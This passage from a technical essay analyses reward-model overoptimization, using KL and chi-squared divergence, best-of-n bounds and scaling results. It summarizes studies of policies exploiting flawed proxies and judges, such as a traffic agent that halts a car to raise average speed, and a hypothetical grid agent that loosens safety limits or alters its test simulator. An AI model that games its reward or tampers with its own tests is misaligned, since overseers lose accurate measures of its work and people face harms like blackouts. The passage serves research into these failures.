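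Only the reinforcement-learning half of this experiment tests capacity. Best-of-*n* doesn't adjust the policy's parameters, so extra parameters only change the baseline distribution and don't give the search more options to choose from.

Two sizes are also too few to establish a trend, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Both policies came from the same family, and both may have been large enough to find whatever weaknesses the reward model had. The result does show that KL divergence can predict the peak for two policies of different sizes when the optimization method stays the same.

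### Nats from different methods

KL divergence worked much less well for comparing the amount of optimization across methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n*, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. Best-of-*n* stays close to the original policy, while reinforcement learning builds each change on the last one. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence of reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

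Some of those changes may have nothing to do with the score. Suppose a model begins one answer in 1,000 with "Certainly", and training makes it begin every answer that way. This adds 6.9 nats to the KL divergence, even if the word has no effect on the proxy or the target. But raising the frequency of a disastrous kind of answer from 0.1% to 10% adds only 0.37 nats. For reasons like these, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize.

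The warning applies to OpenAI's figure of about 10 nats, the KL divergence at which the true objective began to fall under reinforcement learning. Best-of-*n* reaches 10 nats at about 60,000 draws, but the figure doesn't show that 60,000 draws are safe, because with the same proxy the true objective tends to peak at a lower KL divergence under best-of-*n*. A peak at 5 nats, for example, would come at only about 400 draws.

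The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. This is a reason to compare methods by outcome score rather than KL divergence, because an answer's outcome score depends only on how its proxy score ranks in the baseline. But reinforcement learning still had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, then reached a higher peak gold score. As in the experiment with small neural networks, how the system reached a given proxy score affected the true value.

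Gao and colleagues also tried penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it had about the same effect on true value as stopping early. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

### Larger agents and abrupt failures

A different set of experiments makes capacity look more important. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) define an agent's optimization power as its "effective search space of policies", which they say depends on the size of its network, the length of its training, and the precision of its actions and observations. This definition is close to capacity, except that longer training affects what a search finds, not what the network could represent.

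Pan and colleagues trained agents in simulations of road traffic, a COVID outbreak, blood-sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. They used nine flawed proxies for the true reward and varied the networks' parameter count by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. For five proxies, larger networks led to lower true reward, and for four of those five it fell abruptly.

In one traffic simulation, the aim was to shorten journeys, but the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a self-driving car onto a highway. Larger ones learned to stop it before it merged, so that it never slowed the many cars already there. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car's passengers never arrived. In the COVID simulation, the proxy left out the political damage from restrictions, and larger networks imposed them before the public saw much sign of an outbreak. In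 Riverraid, however, when the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and also scored more points, which was the true objective.

Capacity and realized optimization rose together in these comparisons, because the larger networks usually reached higher proxy scores too. Pan and colleagues didn't report KL divergence from a common baseline, which might have separated the explanations. Two of their other experiments give some evidence, since they kept the network's size fixed:

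| What increased | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training time (Riverraid) | Rose | Rose, then fell |
| Precision of actions (traffic) | About the same | Fell |

Stronger selection can explain the first row, but capacity can't, because the set of functions a network can represent doesn't grow with training time. In the second row, the agent had more actions to choose from but gained no proxy reward, which better fits an explanation based on the search space.

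The stopped car is harder to classify. A tiny network could represent a policy of always braking, so the smaller networks could probably have stopped the car too. If so, the larger networks differed in the policy they learned, and the abrupt change was a change in realized optimization.

Even measuring the distance from a baseline might not have revealed the problem. Pan and colleagues tested whether they could recognize bad policies by how much each policy's actions differed from those of a trusted policy. One of their measures was the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. When they compared a bad policy with an acceptable one for the average-speed proxy, the bad policy was further from the trusted policy only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The figure was 45% in the COVID simulation and 89% in a different traffic simulation.

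### Newer comparisons of policy size

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a result closer to that of Gao and colleagues. It compares policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained to answer medical questions. A weak model checked the answers against lists of criteria, and all three policies reached similar scores on this proxy. As training went on, a separate panel of judges rejected a growing share of the criteria that the checker newly counted as met, and this share grew at a comparable rate for every policy size. With proxy scores about equal, size made little difference to how much the policies exploited the checker.

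In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to write stories. The proxy was a 4-billion-parameter judge that picked the better of two stories, and a 32-billion-parameter model stood in for true preferences. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger policies did better as measured by the 32-billion-parameter model. When the judge reasoned before answering, the largest policy still reached the highest peak, but it peaked after about 130 training steps and then declined, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked after 320. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460-step run.

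Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner. But they measured optimization in training steps, and a policy that changes more at each step could peak after fewer steps even if it peaks at the same KL divergence. Their records of KL divergence are too unreliable to check this. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the larger policy had a lower KL divergence after the same number of steps, so we can't assume how steps relate to KL divergence.

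*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares KL divergence across model sizes, using a training method that rewards varied output instead of applying the usual KL penalty. The policy with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimized severely at KL divergences where the policies with 1 billion and 6.9 billion did not immediately collapse. Neither the number of parameters nor the KL divergence predicted which policy would fail.

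Some exploits may be too difficult for a small model. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible exploitation of the proxy appeared only above a certain model size. The measured rate was 0.48 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.65 for one with 14 billion. The models that exploited the proxy also did better on direct questions about how the evaluator worked.

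A threshold like this is compatible with an explanation based on bits. Suppose a large model finds a way to fool the evaluator once in 1,000 answers, and a small model does so once in a billion. The exploit is then about 10 bits from the large model's baseline and about 30 bits from the small one's. Size would matter because it makes the exploit more probable, even if the same number of bits has the same effect after adjusting for that probability. Nobody has tested this by measuring how often policies of different sizes produce the same exploit before optimization.

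*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and colleagues about the size of the policy set. They call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise the proxy's expected score while lowering the true reward. Under mild conditions, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward exists for any finite set of policies. If the set includes every small adjustment to some policy, the only unhackable proxies are equivalent to the true reward or trivial, such as one that gives every policy the same score.

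But this distinction has little to do with the amount of capacity. The set of small adjustments can be arbitrarily small, so for an ordinary randomized policy, even a tiny KL budget allows every adjustment in some such set. The theorem shows that some adjustment would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, but not how much harm it would do or whether training would produce it.

### Best-of-*n* with different proxies

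Best-of-*n* makes it easier to isolate the proxy's contribution, since the KL formula depends only on *n*. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) write that as *n* grows, true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state that any true reward that is bounded and never negative changes direction at most once.

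That claim is too broad. Suppose that, when ranked by proxy score, the bottom 40% of answers are worth 1, the next 59% are worth 0, all but the top 0.01% of the remaining answers are worth 1, and those at the very top are worth 0. The true value of the best of *n* draws then has two turning points:

| Draws | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.00 |

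The best-of-*n* curve can have no more turning points than the curve of average true value against proxy rank. If answers get better up to some point in the ranking and worse after it, the best-of-*n* curve must have one of the four shapes. This pattern may be common, but a developer who sees true value fall after a few draws can't be sure it will keep falling.

Which shape occurs depends on the proxy, as Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found. They drew 8,192 answers per question from the same small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and let each of four reward models pick one. The KL formula gives 11.6 bits in every case, but the changes in accuracy compared with an ordinary answer were very different:

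| Reward model's parameters | School mathematics | Advanced mathematics | Mathematics and chemistry exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +3.3% | −5.6% |
| 2 billion | +4.1% | +15.4% | +7.6% |
| 3 billion | +12.1% | +41.7% | +25.4% |
| 7 billion | +13.1% | +21.7% | +16.2% |

The margins of error are about 1 point in the first column and 4 to 6 points in the others. Larger reward models generally did better, but the one with 3 billion parameters beat the one with 7 billion on advanced mathematics. Higher accuracy on a fixed set of examples doesn't guarantee a better proxy either. Raychev and colleagues found that training with a judge that was 79.2% accurate produced a better policy than training with a later version that was 82.3% accurate.

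Huang and colleagues also derive a bound on how far best-of-*n* falls short of a good policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, once *n* is large enough, the shortfall is at most a constant times

$$\frac{C\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

Here *ε* is the square root of the reward model's average squared error on baseline answers. The *coverage coefficient*, *C*, is the ratio of the good policy's probability for an answer to the baseline's, averaged over answers sampled from the good policy. For example, *C* is 100 if one baseline answer in 100 is correct and the good policy gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the baseline.

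Extra draws reduce the first term because a good answer is more likely to be among them, but they increase the second term because one of the answers is more likely to be badly overrated. In this worst case, reducing the typical error to an eighth of its size allows roughly four times as many draws, or about 2 more bits, before the bound starts to rise.

In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) derive a bound that doesn't grow with *n*. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' result because Aminian and colleagues use the largest error on any answer, while Huang and colleagues use an average, which can be small even if a few errors are enormous. The new bound adds little when *n* is very large, though. If no score is wrong by more than 0.1, the answer with the highest score can be at most 0.2 worse than the best one, by the same argument as for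 finite hypothesis classes. In the limit of large *n*, the new bound is never lower than this 0.2, and it can be much higher if the best answers are rare in the baseline.

Aminian and colleagues also study a softer version of best-of-*n*, which draws *n* answers and picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. In their experiment, a language model with 1 billion parameters answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-*n* got worse at large *n*, and the softer version reduced this decline. The weak reward model had 7 billion parameters and the strong one used for comparison had 8 billion, so the difference in size is unlikely to explain the result.

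### Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence

The √*n* in Huang and colleagues' bound reflects a different measure of distance from the baseline, called *chi-squared divergence*. This is the average ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one, weighted by the new probabilities, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it gives much less weight to outcomes that have become far more likely.

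If *P* is the new distribution, *Q* the baseline and *X* the proxy error, the change in the average error is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[X]-\mathbb{E}_Q[X] = \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\left(\tfrac{P}{Q}-1\right)\big(X-\mathbb{E}_Q[X]\big)\right] \le \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average product of two quantities is at most the square root of the product of their average squares. This bound requires only a finite standard deviation *σ*, whereas the bound *σ*√(2*K*) also requires thin tails. For best-of-*n*, the chi-squared divergence is (*n* − 1)²/(2*n* − 1), or about *n*/2 when *n* is large, so the bound grows with √*n*.

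The earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, in which every row raises the average error by 15 points, shows the difference:

| Threshold | KL divergence (bits) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.028 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 100 million |

A limit on KL divergence most easily permits the most extreme change, which is the first change that a limit on chi-squared divergence rules out. But chi-squared divergence gives a much looser bound when errors are well behaved. For example, if errors follow a bell curve and someone picks at random from the top 1/1,024 of options, the expected error is 3.4*σ*, the KL bound is 3.7*σ*, and the chi-squared bound is 32*σ*.

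Huang and colleagues used chi-squared divergence to design an alternative to best-of-*n*. Their method accepts an answer with a probability proportional to how far the answer's score exceeds a threshold. With a fixed setting, the method's worst-case guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of draws grows. On school mathematics with the weakest reward model, the method raised accuracy by 0.9%, whereas best-of-*n* lowered accuracy by 5.6%. With the strongest reward model, it did slightly worse than best-of-*n*. Many of the differences across their tests were too small to be statistically convincing.

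Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, apply chi-squared divergence to agents that act over many steps. They start from the correlation *r* between proxy and true reward under a baseline policy. If gains are in baseline standard deviations, they prove that

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

For a single choice with bell-curve scores and *r* = 0.9, this bound guarantees that the best of ten draws gains at least 0.7 standard deviations of true value, but it doesn't guarantee any gain for the best of 100. If true values and errors are independent and both follow bell curves, the actual gains are 1.4 standard deviations for the best of ten and 2.3 for the best of 100. The bound is lower than these gains because the correlation alone doesn't rule out a few very large errors.

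The usual KL penalty compares the actions two policies would take in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead use a divergence that compares how often each policy reaches a situation and takes a given action there, which they call its *occupancy measure*. In the blood-sugar simulation, giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in actions, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Comparing actions can miss this, which may be one reason Pan and colleagues' distance measures did poorly in some simulations.

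Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in three of the simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, and in a chatbot experiment with a large reward model as the source of true reward. The table shows true reward, where higher is better, with the best penalty strength for each method:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | COVID | Blood sugar (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
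| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions |

Without a penalty, training left every agent far worse than its baseline. Penalties based on actions prevented this but produced almost no improvement in the COVID and blood-sugar simulations, where penalties based on occupancy did produce an improvement. In the simulations, changing what the divergence compared usually had a larger effect than changing from KL to chi-squared divergence. KL did slightly better than chi-squared in another COVID test, which compared situations but not actions.

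## How much optimization a proxy can support: the information it carries about the target

Bits of optimization and statistical capacity both describe a search, and neither depends on how much information the proxy carries about the target. Huang and colleagues applied the same 11.6 bits of optimization, using best-of-*n*, with four reward models. Accuracy rose with some reward models and fell with others, and neither measure could explain the difference.

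The bounds on the error of a noisy choice also apply to its true value. Suppose every option has the same expected true value beforehand, and true values have thin tails with standard deviation *σ*. (From here on, *σ* describes true values, not errors.) A search with a KL divergence of *K* nats from a random choice can gain at most *σ*√(2*K*) in expected true value. The mutual-information version also limits the gain to *σ*√(2*I*), where *I* is the information the search's choice carries about the true values. If the search sees only the proxy, *I* can't exceed the information the proxy carries about them. A proxy with little information about the target therefore limits the gain, however many bits of optimization the search applies.

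In the hiring example, performance has a standard deviation of 10. When performance and test error both follow bell curves, one score carries

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1+\frac{\text{variance of performance}}{\text{variance of error}}\right)$$

bits about the applicant's performance. The original test gives half a bit per applicant. Compare it with a test whose errors are ten times as large, when the employer hires the top scorer of ten:

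| Standard deviation of test error | Bits of information in ten scores | Bits of optimization | Limit on performance gained | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 21 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

In both rows, the employer selects equally hard from the same number of applicants. The amount of selection sets the limit with the first test, but the information in the scores sets it with the second, where the winner's expected error is about 153 points.

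### A limit set by preference data

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias, derives a limit of this kind from the amount of data behind a reward model. Its model has a fixed set of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. Each response is relevant to any given prompt with probability *p*, so *p* describes how much the prompts' sets of relevant responses overlap. Annotators record which response is better in each of *M* pairs. Whoever picks the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the future prompts.

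The baseline policy chooses among the relevant responses without regard to reward. An informed policy sees the comparisons as well as the prompt, and its average KL divergence from the baseline is at most *K* nats. Aouad and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true gain}] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from *K* is the KL bound again, which applies to true reward because the baseline ignores rewards.

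The limit from *M* comes from counting responses, since *M* comparisons can include at most 2*M* of them. The data contain no information about a response that is in none of the comparisons, so its expected reward is still the average. Any gain must come from responses that are both in the comparisons and relevant to the prompt, and on average there are at most 2*pM* of those. Let *Z* be the largest amount by which any of their rewards exceeds the average, or zero if none does. The expected gain can't exceed the expected value of *Z*.

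For any positive *t*, e<sup>*tZ*</sup> is either 1 or one of the terms e<sup>*t* × lead</sup>, so it is at most 1 plus the sum of those terms. Taking expected values gives

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}] \le 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The remaining steps are the same as for the largest of *N* errors, with 1 + 2*pM* in place of *N*.

This argument would hold even if the annotators had given the exact reward of every response they saw. It therefore applies equally to noisy comparisons, but it can't quantify the loss caused by noise.

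### How the budget should grow

Once *K* exceeds ln(1 + 2*pM*), further optimization can't raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the KL budget grow like the logarithm of the amount of data. Each doubling of the data then justifies about one more bit of optimization. If a prompt makes one response in 100 relevant, the numbers are as follows:

| Comparisons | Largest useful KL divergence (bits) | Limit on true gain | Draws for best-of-*n* to reach that KL divergence |
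|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.7 | 3.3*σ* | 550 |
| 100,000 | 11.0 | 3.9*σ* | 5,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.3 | 4.5*σ* | 54,000 |

A hundred thousand yes-or-no comparisons can contain up to 100,000 bits of information about the rewards, but they support only 11 bits of optimization on any one prompt. Most of that information is about responses that are irrelevant to the prompt or would never win.

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to the limit. They take about √(2*M*) responses and compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking. The policy draws about e<sup>*K*</sup> relevant responses from the ranked ones and returns the best. With very large amounts of data and a large KL budget, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the limit.

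With less data, the gap can be much wider. In the middle row of the table, annotators could rank 447 responses, but only four or five would be relevant to a typical prompt. The best of those has an expected lead of about 1.0*σ*, far below the limit of 3.9*σ*. The logarithmic rule is therefore more useful for deciding how a budget should change as data accumulate than for setting its size.

Huang and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from a different measure of the proxy, its typical error *ε* on baseline answers. They prove that for any method of using the proxy, there are cases where the result falls short of a good policy by at least

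$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C},$$

where *C*, the coverage coefficient, is at least 16. The reason is that a proxy can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the rare answers that matter. Suppose *ε* is 0.02 and the good answers make up 1% of the baseline, so that *C* is 100. If all the error falls on that 1%, its typical size there is 0.2, and the guaranteed shortfall is a quarter of this, or 0.05.

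If the squared error falls in proportion to 1/*M* with more data, *C* can grow in proportion to *M* without increasing this shortfall. Picking at random from a fraction 1/*C* of the baseline takes ln *C* nats, so the KL divergence the proxy can support again grows like ln *M*.

### Why the limit doesn't prove a decline

Aouad and colleagues prove that the limit on true gain stops rising beyond the budget. True gain itself could then fall, level off or keep rising towards that limit, so the theorem doesn't establish their warning that a developer who exceeds the budget risks overoptimization.

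In their own construction, the proxy score of each response is its expected true reward given the comparisons. The expected proxy score of whatever the policy chooses therefore equals its expected true reward, so there is no Goodhart divergence at any KL divergence. True value also never falls as the KL budget grows, because a larger budget still allows everything that a smaller one did. The same holds for an employer who shrinks every test score by the right amount.

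Ordinary reward models have no such guarantee, and the amount of data alone doesn't settle whether true value will decline.

### Testing the logarithm

Aouad and colleagues tested the law using Gao and colleagues' method. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true rewards and labelled pairs of answers from a language model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Every training prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets contained more prompts.

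They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and applied best-of-*n* with *n* up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gain in gold score at any *n*. They also tried reweighting the answers in proportion to e<sup>*β* × proxy score</sup>, which imitates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In some runs they added noise to the labels, which changed 33.6% of them.

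For each combination of proxy size, labels and method, they fitted four curves to the peak gains of ten proxies trained on different amounts of data. The table gives the share of the variation that each curve explains (*R*²) in four of the ten combinations:

| Proxy's parameters | Labels | Method | √(ln *M*) | ln *M* | √*M* | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-*n* | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
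| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-*n* | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-*n* | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to *M* or √*M*, but it barely distinguishes √(ln *M*) from ln *M*. For the smallest proxy the two fit almost equally well, and ln *M* fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. Statistical tests favoured √(ln *M*) for the two larger proxies with exact labels. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a graph of √(ln *M*) against ln *M* is nearly straight, deviating from a line by at most about 4% of its height, so data that fit either curve will also fit the other.

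These fits also concern the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs. They support the law for how much true value a given amount of data can yield, but they are only indirect evidence for the rule for setting the budget.

The experiment also doesn't quite match the theorem's model. In the model, every response has an independent reward, so comparisons provide no information about responses they don't include. In the experiment, the test answers were all new answers to new prompts, so the real proxies succeeded by generalizing. Aouad and colleagues describe *p* as a stylized measure of how well preference data carry over between prompts, but the proof doesn't explain how this happens. The gold scores also departed from bell curves, with a longer tail on the low side in all four prompts that the researchers examined.

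### The information needed for a safe objective

Aouad and colleagues acknowledge an earlier model that takes a similar approach but reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a proxy must contain before a very capable system can safely maximize it.

Marklund and colleagues model a designer, an agent and an environment. An outcome is a full record of what happens. The true reward lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. The designer first supplies information about the true reward, which determines the proxy. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and adopts whatever policy has the highest expected proxy reward. They measure the proxy by its mutual information with the true reward. A fixed-length message from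 the designer must contain at least that many bits.

Marklund and colleagues call an expected true reward catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, which they place between the values of two cases of ignorance. In the first, an untrained humanoid robot acts without any information and will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot maximizes an arbitrary reward function. It would rearrange the world to suit that function, and people would almost certainly hate the result.

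Let *s* be the threshold, and let *v* be the average true reward from maximizing an arbitrary reward function plus half its standard deviation. Call an outcome's *attainability* the probability that a capable agent trying to produce it would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and let *a* be the highest attainability of any outcome. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

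$$\frac{1}{a}\times \mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,v)$$

bits about the true reward, where KL(*s* ‖ *v*) is the KL divergence, in bits, between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities *s* and *v*.

Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a toy case in which every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. One outcome in 1,000 is safe, and the threshold is 0.5. The outcomes are sorted at random into a billion lists, and the environment makes only one list attainable. The agent picks the outcome on that list with the highest proxy reward. Since the designer doesn't know which list it will be, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first on at least half of the lists. An arbitrary proxy would do this for only one list in 1,000. The improvement takes an average of about 4 bits per list, or 4 billion bits altogether.

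That is half a gigabyte, but Marklund and colleagues suggest that real systems could require far more. They imagine an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, with a proxy based on the number of power cuts and the results of simulated tests. The agent could reduce power cuts by loosening the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, and could pass the tests by altering the simulator, which would risk a catastrophic blackout. The designer can forbid each trick that somebody thinks of, but there are too many to list. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes in case most of them prove unattainable.

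### Where the conclusion depends on independence

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is safe gives no information about any other. The designer must then identify safe outcomes one by one. But if safe outcomes have something in common, a short rule may pick out a vast number of them, just as a few lines of code could produce the ten million identical digits.

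Marklund and colleagues recognize the problem and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that *a* becomes the highest attainability of any group. They argue that this changes little, because a group is no easier to attain than one of its members if similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments.

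The result depends heavily on that last assumption. Suppose each outcome is attainable with a probability of one in a billion, independently of the others, and a group contains ten billion outcomes. The agent can then almost certainly attain some member of the group, so 1/*a* falls from a billion to about 1, and the requirement in the toy case falls from 4 billion bits to 4. The grid seems closer to this case, because an operator can keep the lights on in many different ways, even though any particular record of a year's sensor readings will almost never be attainable.

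The theorem also assumes that the true reward is unrelated to what is attainable. This may be false of human preferences, because people form them largely by living with outcomes that somebody was able to produce.

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) shows how much structure can help in learning from preferences. It assumes that every response is either good or bad and that the true reward belongs to a known class of functions. The learner sees prompts, each with several baseline responses marked good or bad, and must then pick a good response to a new prompt from a similar list.

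Hanneke and colleagues define the *alignment dimension* of the class in much the same way as VC dimension. The class shatters a set of response pairs, each with its prompt, if for every way of choosing a winner in each pair, some function in the class labels all the winners good and all the losers bad. The alignment dimension is the largest *d* for which the class shatters some set of *d* pairs. They prove that a finite amount of data is enough for reliable selection if and only if this dimension is finite.

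For example, if a response is good when it is shorter than some unknown limit, the dimension is 0. The shortest response on the list is good if any of them is, so the learner needs no data. If the good responses might be either those shorter than the limit or those longer than it, the dimension is 1, because the learner has to find out which. If any response may be good or bad regardless of the others, as in Marklund and colleagues' first theorem, the dimension is infinite when there are infinitely many responses.

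The relevant statistical capacity is that of the set of possible *targets*, not the set of options. Hanneke and colleagues credit earlier work with a similar result for a finite class of *N* possible rewards, where the learner's shortfall after *m* examples is at most a constant times (ln *N*)/*m*. To keep this bound from growing, the number of examples has to increase in proportion to the number of bits needed to single out the target.

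Their theorem covers much weaker optimization than Marklund and colleagues' does, because the learner chooses only from ordinary baseline responses. If at least 10% of those are good, 47 draws will include a good one 99% of the time, and choosing among them stays within 5.6 bits of the baseline. The theorem provides no such guarantee for an agent that searches for outcomes unlike any in its training data. It also requires correct labels and a class that contains the true reward.

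### What a constrained optimizer can do

Marklund and colleagues' own remedy is to replace the perfect maximizer with an agent that is penalized for KL divergence from a baseline. The baseline picks at random among the best policies available to somebody with no information. They prove that however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit and some penalty strength give a higher expected true reward than the baseline. They call this "Goldilocks' Law".

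In the proof, the proxy is a small multiple *η* of the true reward plus independent noise. Reducing *η* can make the proxy's information about the true reward arbitrarily small. At the start, each unit of optimization pressure raises expected true reward by *η* times the average variance in true reward among the baseline policies. This is positive as long as some of those policies are sometimes better than others. Similarly, the noisy hiring test's ten scores contained only 0.07 bits about performance, but using them still raised performance by 1.5 points.

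The theorem shows that a helpful proxy exists, but it doesn't show that every proxy helps when optimized only slightly. It assumes that the noise is unrelated to true value. Wahi's proxy that overrated the most common output did harm from the first bit of optimization. The theorem also gives no way to find the right penalty or estimate how large the benefit will be.

Marklund and colleagues interpret KL penalties and early stopping as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. Touchette and Lloyd (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved how much such knowledge can improve control. A controller that acquires *b* bits of information about a system can reduce the uncertainty of the system's final state by at most *b* bits more than the best controller that acts blindly. Suppose the system is a random string of five binary digits, and a controller can flip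 any of them. If the controller can't see the string, all 5 bits of uncertainty remain. If it sees two digits, it can set both to zero, which leaves 3 bits.

But reducing uncertainty is only one kind of influence. Suppose a system can dictate a million-bit message once it enters a 50-bit password. Learning those 50 bits gives it control over a million. Restricting how much an agent learns may therefore do little to limit its influence if the few things it learns are the important ones.

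An agent might remain more useful if its proxy were not fixed in advance. In the toy case, the designer needed 4 billion bits because the proxy had to work for any of a billion lists. A designer who could wait to see which list was attainable would need only about 4 bits to put a safe outcome at the top of that list. Marklund and colleagues suggest that agents should keep learning what the designer wants while they act, for instance by asking about outcomes they are unsure of. They leave open under what conditions this would prevent a catastrophe, and whether their result applies to systems trained with an objective and then deployed with fixed parameters, since such systems may no longer be maximizing anything.
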